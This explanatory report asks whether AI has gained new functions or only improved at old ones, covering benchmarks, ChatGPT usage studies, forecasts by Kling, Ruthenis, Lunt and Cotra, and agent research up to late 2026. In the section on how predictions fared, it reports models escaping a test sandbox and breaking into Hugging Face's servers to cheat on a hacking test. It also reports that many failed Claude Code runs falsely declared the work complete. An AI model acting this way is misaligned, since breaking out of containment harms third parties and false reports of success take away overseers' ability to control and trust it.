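# Whether AI Is Gaining New Functions or Only Getting Better at the Ones It Has

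## What the question asks and how it arose

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from large amounts of data and can carry out many different tasks, such as answering questions, writing programs and making images. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI launched in late 2022. Few people who follow the field doubt that such systems have improved since then, but they disagree about what kind of improvement it has been. One view is that AI is now only getting better at a fixed set of tasks. Another is that AI keeps gaining new abilities, so each year's systems can do kinds of work that earlier ones could not do at all. A third is that progress is fast, but that AI that can do whole jobs, AI that can improve itself and general-purpose robots all remain far off. These views overlap, since someone can believe that AI keeps gaining new abilities and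 also that useful robots are decades away.

### Function and quality

In this report, a *function* is a kind of task that a system can carry out at a usable standard. *Quality* is how well a system performs a function it already has, in accuracy, reliability or finish.

Suppose a company asks an AI model to draft a supply contract. Last year's model left out the termination clause and used one defined term in two senses. This year's model makes neither mistake, so the quality of its drafting has improved. Now suppose a model sends the draft to the supplier's lawyers, reads their changes, works out which ones the company can accept, concedes on price to get better delivery dates, and returns with an agreed text, all without help. Negotiating the contract unaided is a new function, because even perfect drafting doesn't include any of those steps.

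Real cases are harder to classify. In a comment on economist Arnold Kling's July 2026 essay *Is AI Progress Stalling?*, a lawyer reported that the newest ChatGPT model drafted better than its predecessors, but cared more that the system could now open files in an online drive without waiting for uploads. The lawyer's task is the same, but this access removes a chore from it, and would do so even if the drafting had not improved.

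Researchers have drawn much the same distinction when writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, separate performance, which is how a system compares with people on a given task, from generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen threshold. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the terms "proficiency" and "versatility" instead, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, also treats being highly capable and being highly general as separate dimensions. The everyday word "capability" covers both. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define capabilities as the tasks or functions that something can perform and how competently it can perform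 them. By that definition, a statement that AI capabilities are rising could mean that AI can perform more functions, that it performs existing ones better, or both.

Whether an improvement counts as a new function depends on how well an AI must do a task before it is credited with that function. The scale that Morris and colleagues use starts at "Emerging" (equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better), and its next level is "Competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult). In September 2023 they judged the leading language models Competent at a few tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, and only Emerging at most others, including mathematics. Those models therefore had many functions if the threshold was Emerging, but few if it was Competent. If a model's mathematics then improves past the level of the median skilled adult, an observer using the Competent threshold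 will record a new function, while one using the Emerging threshold will record an improvement in an existing function, even if they agree about everything the model does.

### The systems in question

Most of the argument concerns large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple processing units, with adjustable connection strengths called weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, and after each wrong prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet a good assistant, so developers add post-training, in which they refine it with chosen examples and feedback on its answers.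 The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models.

Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, a form of post-training, comes up often in this debate. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the good ones. A task is verifiable if a computer can quickly and automatically judge which attempts were good, for example by running a program against its tests or comparing a sum with the known answer. Messy tasks, which have unclear goals, slow feedback or other people involved, lack such a check. Contract negotiation is messy because the harm from a bad concession may not appear for years.

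Even where the check exists, the method uses computing power inefficiently. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an episode of the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Rob Wiblin (2026) explains that a model may reason for hundreds of pages and then be told only whether its answer is right or wrong, not which step made it so. Wiblin cites the researcher Toby Ord's estimate that this kind of training may use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as pre-training.

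Reinforcement learning of this kind helped produce *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, notes that the changes behind these models (heavier reinforcement learning, more computing power at the time of use and the written-out reasoning) arrived within the same few months, which makes it hard to credit any one of them.

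An agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps to reach a goal. Developers surround the model with software that gives it, for example, a web browser, a memory and a way to run programs. An agent asked to fix a bug can open the files, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try again, whereas a plain chatbot would suggest a fix and leave the user to apply and test it.

Researchers compare these systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In SWE-bench, for example, the tasks are real faults in widely used open-source software, and an agent scores by fixing them. Benchmarks have a few known problems. The questions may leak into a model's training data, which inflates the score. A benchmark may also become saturated, meaning that the best systems all score too close to full marks for it to separate them. Bengio and colleagues also describe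 an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do well on such tests but worse in ordinary use.

### Three ways to count functions

Whether the number of functions is growing depends on how one counts them. One can count by medium (the types of input and output a system handles), by task, or by whole role, and these counts give different answers for the contract example.

| What happens | Count by medium | Count by task | Count by role |
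| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model drafts contracts with fewer mistakes | no change | no change | no change |
| A model that handled only text starts to make usable video | +1 | at least +1 | no change |
| A model negotiates a contract unaided | no change | +1 | no change |
| A system takes over everything a company's contracts lawyer does | no change | +1 for each task it could not do before | +1 |

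AI can take on new work without handling a new medium, so counting functions by medium can easily make it look as if AI stopped gaining them in 2023. There are few media to count. Bengio and colleagues list text (which includes computer code), images, video and robotic actions, and by mid-2023 language models already handled more than text. Morris and colleagues discuss Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who argued that year that such models were already AGI, partly because they could take in and produce several media. Most office work also ends in text. Contracts, mathematical proofs, programs and the commands an agent uses to operate a browser are all text. A system can therefore go from answering questions about software to building it over many hours without adding an entry to the list of media. The list was not quite complete in 2023, though, because realistic short video became usable only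 later and robot control was still at an early stage at the start of 2026.

Counting functions by task captures changes that a list of media misses. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading systems could not reliably write working software from a simple prompt when ChatGPT launched, but could three years later. They also list what most experts agreed AI could and could not do in early 2026, with carrying out projects of several days independently among the things it could not. Each task that moves from "could not" to "could" counts as a new function. However, the total depends on how finely tasks are divided. "Drafting contracts" is one task, or a hundred if leases, licences, loan agreements and other types are listed separately, so someone can make the total grow as fast as they like by dividing tasks further. The count is therefore meaningful only if the list of tasks is fixed in advance.

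Counting by role is the strictest of the three. A system that does nine of a lawyer's ten tasks adds nine functions by task but none by role. Roles can also change during the count. Demirer, Horton and colleagues, in a paper on how AI automates chains of tasks, point out that the standard economic model of automation treats production as a set of independent tasks. They expect the larger and longer-run effects to come from reorganising work, including how firms define jobs. If a machine takes over drafting, the contracts lawyer's job changes, and a count by role could stay at zero despite a great deal of change.

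### How opinion moved

Until 2024, the AI industry mostly assumed that bigger models would be better. *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024) traces the idea to 2017, when researchers at the Chinese company Baidu showed that more data and computing power brought predictable gains. OpenAI named such patterns "scaling laws" in 2020. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took roughly a hundred times the computing power of GPT-3.

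In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's unreleased model Orion had fallen short of the company's expectations. A column in the Taipei Times (2024) relayed Bloomberg's reporting that Orion was not much better at coding than GPT-4 and that Google was seeing only incremental gains. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said that the gains from larger models had levelled off. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, announced that AI had hit a wall, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered that there was no wall. Booth advised some caution about everyone involved, because the AI companies had investors to reassure and Sutskever had just founded a firm that had less computing power than its rivals and would benefit if model size stopped mattering.

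By then OpenAI had already turned from size to reasoning models. It had released the first, o1, in September, and it announced a stronger one, o3, on 20 December. Lovely (2025), in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, complained that many mainstream outlets ignored o3 while still running headlines about a slowdown. Lovely's explanation was that the gains were in areas like graduate-level science, which most users never ask a chatbot to do.

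Optimism in the industry rose sharply. Altman declared in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and forecasters on the website Metaculus expected strong AGI in July 2031. A year later, they expected it in November 2033. Wiblin attributes much of this change to disappointment with training on mathematics and code. People had expected it to make models good at messier tasks too, such as booking a flight or organising an event, but it mostly did not.

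GPT-5 came out in August 2025, during this retreat, and more than 4,000 users petitioned OpenAI to bring back an older model. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport called GPT-5 "just fine" and wondered whether AI would stay about this good for a while. In October the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as slop and thought making them work would take another decade.

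Karpathy reversed that judgement within two months. In December tens of thousands of programmers were trying Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 through the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and many found they could hand over substantial projects. "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer," Karpathy wrote. Wiblin admits to being surprised too in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a follow-up episode recorded in July 2026. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had removed any of the supposed obstacles, such as models' inability to keep learning on the job. The models had simply become less likely to make a mistake at each step, until delegating a well-specified task was quicker than doing it.

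Mathematics came next. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In July, Kling wrote of not using AI for anything that would have been impossible two years earlier. Kling had seen stories about AI getting much better at mathematics, but had no mathematics problems to solve. Larger mathematical results followed in the autumn.

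## The view that AI now does the same things better

People who think AI is only getting better at what it already does hold that view for different reasons. Some base it on their own use of the products, some on a change in how companies train models, and others on the design of the models themselves. Few would accept every part of the case. Kling states it most plainly, in a July 2026 essay, but argues for only a small part of it.

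### Two years without a new use

Kling had read that models could now work for a long time on a coding project or operate a computer, but had found no new use for AI in two years. Kling had no pressing coding project, and tried the agents without getting anything worth the effort.

The essay contrasts this with the early Web. Kling ran a commercial website from 1994 to 1999, when sites could do something new every few months. Netscape, the company behind the leading browser, introduced cookies, which let a site recognise a returning visitor, and JavaScript, which lets a page run small programs. Kling tried both, and put a database behind every page. These were new functions. Once a site could recognise its visitors, it could keep a shopping basket for each of them, which better-looking pages alone would not have made possible.

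Kling also thinks AI lacks the layer of developers that the Web had between its core technology and the public. Webmasters and web developers stood between Netscape and the public and turned each new tool into something people wanted, as app developers later did for smartphones. In AI, Kling sees laboratories building the core technology and end users experimenting with it, with hardly anyone in between. OpenAI's "GPTs" (customised versions of ChatGPT that users can build) and Claude's "skills" could have started such a layer, but Kling sees no surge of activity around either. Perhaps developers can't make money from them, or fear that the laboratories will copy whatever succeeds.

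The thin layer of outside developers between AI laboratories and their customers is better evidence about the AI business than about what AI can do. A browser was no use to a shopkeeper until somebody built an online shop, so most of the Web's new functions reached the public through developers. General-purpose models depend less on outside developers. When a model becomes able to carry out a programming project, customers can get that ability straight from the laboratory, as they did with Anthropic's Claude Code. We would expect a thin layer if models had stalled, but also if they were gaining functions so fast that outsiders had little left to sell.

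Kling takes seriously the question in the essay's subtitle, "Or is it me?" Kling was in middle age when the Web took off, is now over seventy, and admits to having less stamina and perhaps less imagination.

The lawyer who replied below the essay had a very different two years, finding a "game changer" about every six months, and now regards the old way of drafting pleadings and motions as obsolete. The lawyer lists better drafts, direct access to files, models that reason before answering and new ways of prompting, none of which is a new kind of legal task. This experience therefore fits the view that AI does the same things better, but it also suggests that such improvements can be enough to change how a profession works. Another reader wrote that AI "can only amplify and accelerate, it cannot drive and generate end to end".

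### What people use ChatGPT for

Kling is one user, but there are now large studies of what others do. In mid-2025, three quarters of ChatGPT conversations were about practical guidance, information or writing, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Over the previous year, writing had fallen from 36% to 24% of use, according to Kuber Studio's *How People use ChatGPT and Why You Should Care*, while seeking information had risen from 14% to 24%, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. A falling share does not necessarily mean less use. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the same research, reports that work fell from about half of all messages in June 2024 to about 27% in July 2025, while the number of work messages more than tripled.

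The same three categories still led in 2026. The fastest-growing use was making, analysing and finding images and other media. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that this use reached 7.8% of messages after the company released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April. In this case, at least, people's habits seem to have followed a change in what the system could do.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also supports Kling's view. It distinguishes between asking for information, delegating a task and "expressing", which includes looking for emotional support. Information seeking declined modestly, and expressing grew to roughly a fifth of conversations in each country. Delegation did not grow, though one might expect it to if AI were gaining functions that ordinary people wanted.

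Two other studies followed users over time. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) measured the range of topics each participant raised using Shannon diversity, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each topic's share of a person's conversations. This is zero for someone who only asks about one topic, and grows as conversations spread more evenly over more topics. Topic diversity rose steadily, with a marked increase after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model, and participants moved towards sensitive subjects such as health.

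*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that usage trends differed between products. Among users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, simple look-ups fell from 62.4% of tasks in the first ten days of the study to 49.2% in the last ten. The shares of two more demanding tasks rose, information gathering from 12.7% to 19.2% and text generation from 6.1% to 11.6%. In WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, information gathering fell from 22.7% to 11.3%.

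The leading categories of use are stable, the shares within them shift, and the range of topics per person has widened in the one study that measured it. There is little sign that use is narrowing overall.

Even a stable mix of uses would not show that AI had stopped gaining functions, because the categories are broad. If someone asks why a spreadsheet formula fails, and two years later has the system build the whole spreadsheet, both requests may count as technical help. The data also leave out many of the people most likely to have found new functions. OpenAI's regularly updated figures, which now cover September 2026, exclude enterprise accounts and Codex, its coding agent, and the company warns that they probably underrepresent business and technical use. A better model also doesn't give people new needs. Kling, for example, has no mathematics problems for it to solve.

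New uses also don't necessarily mean that AI has gained new functions. A reader of Newport's essay on GPT-5 compared AI to electricity, which stayed the same while people found thousands of uses for it. People may start asking ChatGPT about their health because they have come to trust it, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* treats the widening range of topics as a possible sign of such trust.

### Rival models becoming alike

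Another reason the AI field can seem to be settling down is that competing products increasingly resemble one another. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, according to the *2026 AI Index Report*, an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Mint's *The AI World Order, and India's place in it*, which summarises the survey, adds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are narrowing the gap with the rest.

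Rival models can become alike while all of them gain functions, since each laboratory can copy what the others have shown to be possible. The narrow gap between them, which people call convergence, therefore doesn't show that the field is converging on a fixed set of functions. The Stanford survey reports both the narrow gap and that AI capability "is not plateauing". It found that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, rose from 60% to near 100% in a single year.

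Some of the resemblance may also come from saturated benchmarks, which would hide a large difference between systems on harder questions. Stanford HAI also warns, in the survey's technical chapter, that up to 42% of the questions in one widely used benchmark are invalid, and that a model's rank on Arena, a popular leaderboard, may partly reflect adaptation to that platform. The gap between first and second place doesn't show whether the field has settled on fixed functions. Testing that would require tracking how many tasks on a fixed list at least one model can do for the first time each year.

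### Smaller returns from bigger models

Newport describes how models could score better without gaining many new functions. Up to GPT-4, heavier pre-training brought large leaps in what the models could do. When the returns diminished, the companies turned to post-training. "Pre-training can be said to produce the vehicle; post-training soups it up," Newport writes. On this account, the models after GPT-4 were tuned versions of models the companies had already built. They did better on specific benchmarks, but Gary Marcus told Newport that few companies seemed to find the 2025 models much more useful than those of 2024.

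Stanford University's AI100 study, which convenes a panel of experts every five years, supports the first half of this account. The first of twelve main points in its third report, published on 10 November 2026, is that more data and computing power drove the chief advances of the past five years, but developers are now running into limits on both (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). New, high-quality data is running short, and the computing power for frontier models costs too much (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The panel expects the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason before they answer.

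A shortage of data limits one way of improving models, but the panel thinks developers are already moving to others, and it does not conclude that progress will stop. The last of the twelve points Smith lists is that the pace has been unprecedented, and that if it continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) describes a talk by Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the panel, on why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling would go.

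The AI100 report also remarks that AI "is not yet paying its way", which compares what AI earns with what it costs. Constantin explains that the panel could find no trace of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. This seems to support Kling's side, but a technology can keep gaining functions and still lose money, particularly when investment in data centres and chips has surpassed earlier booms.

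The second half of Newport's account has held up less well than the first, as programmers' enthusiasm for Claude Code at the end of 2025 showed. Heavy post-training on code was a focused improvement, as Newport described, but programming is a large field, and tuning a model for one field can still add functions within it. A reader of the essay separately objected to its title, arguing that AI might keep improving even if language models stopped, because human brains show that much more capable systems are possible.

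### Progress that no longer tracks general ability

In March 2025, five months before GPT-5 was released, Thane Ruthenis posted *A Bear Case* (2025) on the forum LessWrong. It gave a more general reason to expect disappointment. Ruthenis accepts that bigger models will keep improving on perplexity, the measure that scaling laws use for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Ruthenis doubts that lower perplexity will keep making models more useful or intelligent. Ruthenis expects progress to continue, but along dimensions that "decouple from the intuitive 'getting generally smarter' metric".

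Ruthenis thinks reinforcement learning will not close the gap. It can make a model reliable in its training environments, but the benefit won't carry over much to tasks whose results are hard to check.

Ruthenis pictures a language model's competence as scattered points, whereas people tend to imagine an oddly shaped region, strong in some subjects and weak in others. Each point is a problem whose solution appeared in the training data, with a small neighbourhood of similar problems around it. This would explain why a model can do one task well and fail at another so similar that anyone who could do the first could do the second. On this view, more training adds points but does not give the model what Ruthenis calls genuine agency, the capacity to stay on target through a long task once its details no longer fit any memorised template.

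Ruthenis thinks many users feel that the models are getting smarter partly because people rate a model as more intelligent when its personality is more appealing, and partly because users do some of the thinking themselves. When a model brainstorms ten vague ideas, the person who recognises the good one and sharpens it may credit the model with the result.

A commenter on the essay goes further and calls every improvement since GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, "window dressing". In the commenter's view, later models solve harder puzzles but do nothing that GPT-3.5 wasn't already fundamentally capable of. Ruthenis is more moderate, granting that larger sets of templates make models useful for "marginally more tasks", each of which is a new function if functions are counted by task. Ruthenis therefore predicts that models will gain functions slowly and unevenly, without the general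 intelligence that would let them work out the rest for themselves. Ruthenis still expects someone to discover a different approach to AI, probably in the 2030s, with catastrophic results.

The picture of scattered points is hard to test because outsiders seldom know what is in the training data, so a critic can attribute almost any new achievement to some example in it. One reader complained that Ruthenis would accept only AGI itself as disproof, and no intermediate step. Another replied that this might be how things are, and that people may not be able to see AGI coming until the last moment. Google DeepMind's video model Veo 3 does provide some relevant evidence. Stanford HAI reports that, in tests on more than 18,000 videos, Veo 3 could simulate buoyancy and solve mazes without training on those tasks. It is not a language model, but its designers built it on similar principles of learning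 from huge amounts of data.

### Shallow and deep thinking

In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, the programmer Lunt attributes the problem to the models' design. The essay is a response to *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development within about two years. Lunt divides human thought into two kinds. Shallow thinking is recall and step-by-step processing, including arithmetic of any length. Deep thinking happens when the unconscious mind makes a new and useful connection, and it is the source of clever jokes, good business ideas and scientific breakthroughs. Lunt thinks most human thought is shallow, so a machine that is good only at shallow thinking can do a lot. In Lunt's view, all of AI's recent gains have been in shallow thinking.

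One of Lunt's two main architectural reasons is that language models are very wide but not very deep. GPT-3 passes each word through 96 layers in turn, but its widest layers contain 49,152 units. The model can carry out only about 96 successive steps while producing a single word, so it can't solve a problem that needs more steps than that in one word. Lunt's example is the procedure in the Collatz conjecture, which halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 27, this takes 111 steps, so the model can't state the number of steps straight away unless it has memorised the answer.

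According to Lunt, the width causes a different problem because it leaves room to memorise, whereas a person has to boil experience down to general principles. Lunt describes the result as "10,000 morons stapled together". A very wide network might store the idea that correlation is not causation once for psychology papers and again for software testing, and never connect the two.

The other architectural reason is that information in these networks flows only forwards. Exploring a hard problem means trying an approach, abandoning it and going back, whereas a language model commits to each word and then runs again to produce the next. Lunt compares this to having to stop every ten seconds, write down one word and lose all memory of the problem apart from the words on the page. Writing out the reasoning helps, since the model can at least write that an approach has failed, but Lunt regards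 this as a hack.

Some of this is overstated. In the standard design, the model keeps intermediate results from each layer's processing of earlier words and draws on them for each new one, so it does not start again from the bare text. It can't pass the output of its last layer back to its first, except by writing a word. The limit of 96 steps is also per word, so a model that writes out its reasoning gets another 96 steps with every word and can work through the Collatz sequence one line at a time. Long exploration is therefore clumsy and takes a lot of computation, but the design doesn't show that models can't do it. Lunt calls the forecast a guess, based on intuition from working with the models on real code.

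### How the predictions have fared

Lunt and Ruthenis both wrote down what they expected, so their views are easier to check than those of most commentators. Lunt's forecasts run to the end of 2027. Most are predictions that something will not happen, so events could already have refuted them but can't confirm them until the period ends.

| Prediction | Made by | Due | In December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
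| AI produces no important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident | Lunt | end of 2027 | failed |
| Nothing particularly scary happens | Lunt | end of 2027 | failed |
| AI stays on task much longer without supervision | Lunt | end of 2027 | already true |
| Models still make mistakes that no five-year-old would make | Lunt | end of 2027 | holds so far |
| AI does not fully automate AI research | Lunt | end of 2027 | holds so far |
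| AI takes few jobs outside a few fields | Lunt | end of 2027 | holds so far |
| No useful humanoid robots | Lunt | end of 2027 | holds so far |
| People broadly agree that language models are levelling off | Lunt | end of 2027 | not yet due, and not true so far |
| The evidence leaves little room for rival views | Ruthenis | end of 2025 | failed |
| Reports of AI innovating by itself prove misleading or cherry-picked | Ruthenis | no date | failed in mathematics |
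| Training on verifiable tasks carries over little to messy ones | Ruthenis | no date | largely holds |
| Language models are useful tools but not AGI | Ruthenis | 2030s | not yet due |

Lunt's most important failure is over scientific breakthroughs, because the theory of deep thinking depends on them. The mathematical results of 2026 count against that theory. Lunt could reply that mathematics turned out to need less deep thinking than people supposed, but the essay names scientific breakthroughs as a product of deep thinking, so this reply would change what the theory covers after the results were known. The theory is still easier to defend for jokes and business ideas, which nobody can check automatically.

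The other clear failure came in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had ordered this, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The test measured hacking ability, and the models broke in to try to cheat on it.

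Lunt's claims have held up better on everyday competence and on work. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026) reports that a leading model that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time. It also reports productivity gains of 14% to 26% in customer support and software development, close to Lunt's estimate that AI made a programmer less than 25% more productive. Those figures may predate much of the move to coding agents that began in December 2025.

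Infobae cites a Stanford estimate that employment has lagged among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations AI affects most, such as programming and customer service. In June 2026 it was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed work. A study by Anthropic found no extra unemployment in such occupations, but it did find slower hiring of young people. Danish data showed no effect on earnings or hours. Lunt's prediction allowed for losses in a few specific fields, so it still stands.

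Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that the research tasks AI can complete inside those companies are far shorter than influential forecasts imply. Naam still calls AI's abilities impressive and does not claim that they have plateaued. Mint reports that robots in the Stanford survey completed only 12% of tasks in homes.

Ruthenis was partly right about GPT-5, predicting that it would be a smaller step than its predecessor. Early reviews fit that, although there is no agreed way to measure such steps. Ruthenis also expected rival views to have faded by the end of 2025, but that was when many sceptical programmers changed their minds. Ruthenis was right to single out mathematics as the main danger to the forecast. Ruthenis did not expect AI to solve mathematics, but conceded that if it did, the consequences were impossible to estimate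 and "might invalidate the rest of my predictions". AI has not solved mathematics as a whole, but it has come much closer than Ruthenis expected.

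## The view that AI keeps gaining new functions

Some observers think that AI regularly gains new abilities, and that mathematics is just the clearest example. They argue that any list of things AI can't do describes only the models tested, and that much of it will soon be wrong.

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) make this claim most boldly in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a September paper that combines a survey of earlier work on AI agents in science with an experiment of their own. They write that "abilities absent in one generation of models have appeared in the next", and that AI has so far gone past every plateau people predicted for it. In 2022, for example, sceptics said that deep learning, the method behind today's large models, was reaching diminishing returns. Wiblin also observes that people kept finding reasons why AI progress was about to stall, and that it never did.

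### Limits that did not last

Gusev and Bernal Neira treat a failed test as evidence about that model on that date, but when a model passes, they expect later models to keep the ability and add to it. They therefore look for tests that researchers repeated on later models, where the gains are large. On the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, where an agent has to reproduce the results of a published study, no system scored above 21% in 2024, but a model from late 2025 reached 78%. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the top score rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026. When the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of its problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of a different, later set of problems from the same benchmark.

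A higher score means better quality, but it can also bring a new function. An agent that reproduces one study in five is hardly usable, while one that reproduces nearly four in five would be useful to many people. Other limits disappeared altogether. In 2024, The AI Scientist, a system that carries out and writes up machine-learning research, needed a person to write a template for each experiment, but its 2025 version did not.

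Better software around a model can also remove a limit. In one study, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for six days from the same starting points as two human teams preparing conference papers, and experts rejected both of its papers. Google's ScientistTwo also uses Opus 4.8 to write code and run experiments, yet human reviewers rated its papers as highly as ones that conferences had accepted. But Google ran that evaluation itself and chose tasks with automatic scoring, so the comparison is only suggestive.

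Researchers choose which tests to repeat, which weakens this evidence. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no later results for some of the tests on which agents had done worse than people. Tests with automatic scoring take little work to repeat, and they measure the verifiable tasks that developers can most easily train models to do. The repeated tests therefore probably make progress look more general than it is.

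The argument could also become impossible to refute. A critic like Ruthenis can attribute any success to something in the training data, and an optimist can blame any failure on an outdated model. Gusev and Bernal Neira avoid this by accepting that progress could still plateau. They say a plateau would undermine their forecast that agents will move far ahead of people in some fields, but not their claims about what agents can already do.

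Researchers also disagree about whether new abilities appear suddenly or only seem to because of how people measure them. Gusev and Bernal Neira think capability keeps improving either way. If the improvement is smooth, AI gains a new function simply by becoming good enough at a task to be used for it.

### Research without supervision

Their own experiment tested whether agents could do research without anyone supplying the ideas. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a short description of a topic or field, a folder of papers and access to computing tools, and told them to make real, correct and useful progress and not to stop. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. In a sixth area they proposed laboratory experiments, which nobody has yet carried out.

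Gusev and Bernal Neira spent the first part of 2026 building tools that kept a person closely involved, but got no meaningful results from them. They concluded that their supervision had mostly made the agents stop and wait. Some of the new results came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already been on sale for almost two months, so the models could already do this work before the researchers noticed.

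The two researchers infer that agents can already do a large part of routine theoretical research, at least in fields like theirs. If so, AI has gained a function, since earlier systems mostly relied on people to choose the problem or supply an automatic way to score the answers. A full review of the output would take months. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, but they don't claim that everything is correct or new.

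Other studies give reasons for that review. On a benchmark of 97 complete scientific workflows, the best systems finished 20. Among the Claude Code runs examined more closely, three quarters of the failures ended with a message saying the work was complete. Those tests used older models, and the newest ones do much better on at least one similar benchmark, Terminal-Bench Science. On its 70 research tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol 22%, Claude Fable 5.1 53% and GPT-6 Astra 65%.

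### Ten tasks chosen in advance

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, listed ten tasks in mid-January 2026 and scored the list on 13 August on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). Because the list was fixed, readers can use it to count new functions.

The list covers five areas, with two tasks in each. Cotra was fairly sure that AI could do none of the ten in January. In each area, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. At those odds, AI would be expected to manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. The original post on Planned Obsolescence allows computing costs up to about what a person would charge for the same work.

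| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status in August | Harder task (20%) | Status in August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game play | Play *Pokémon*, or a similarly difficult game, as well as a typical ten-year-old | done | Win at *Slay the Spire 2* about as often as a top player | not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | far off |
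| Video | Make a fairly coherent four-minute film with at least two characters | close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | not done, but possible this year |
| Game design | Make a simple visual novel with two hours of play | probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure, or a visual novel, to match or beat a named favourite | not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | ambiguous; by October AI had passed the mathematical part |

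The clearest successes were in games and mathematics. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, and in June Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours of play. In July, several AI systems scored 42 out of 42 at the olympiad. A year earlier, the best models had all failed on the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest.

Cotra included games to test how well an agent learns by trial and error, without software designed for that particular game. Cotra thinks a fair comparison with a child would count the computing each uses. Cotra estimates that a child's brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and that a leading model uses about 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token (roughly three quarters of a word). By these rough estimates, 50 hours of a child's play takes as much computing as 450 million tokens from the model. Cotra concludes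 that Claude learned the game more efficiently than a child would.

*Slay the Spire 2*, a card game that demands more planning, was still too hard for the agents. Even with software built specially for the game, they won six of ten games at the lowest difficulty and none of the 21 they played two levels higher.

Cotra delegated much of the scoring to Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose scores sometimes differed. Fable first counted the four-minute film as done, but the best examples the two models could find were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Both models rated it likely that AI had made a passable visual novel. Cotra suspected that the games they found involved more human revision than the task allowed, but thought a good agent could probably complete the task as specified.

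The birthday party was the strangest case, because Cotra felt that AI had every component it needed, yet could find no public example. Fable guessed that somebody had done it without reporting it, while Sol guessed that nobody had. Perhaps an agent could do it, but only with more preparation and money than anyone would want to spend on a child's party. AI was much further from being able to plan a wedding. A company that could offer this service would have an obvious market, so Cotra would expect to have heard of the first wedding that AI planned from start to finish. Cotra attributes the gap to limits in agents' reliability and judgement, which matter more in a project of that size.

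Overall, Cotra estimated that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than forecast. Mathematics was well ahead, game play and game design were a little ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on schedule. Cotra does not habitually underestimate AI, having overestimated progress on almost every benchmark in a similar set of forecasts for 2025 made a year earlier.

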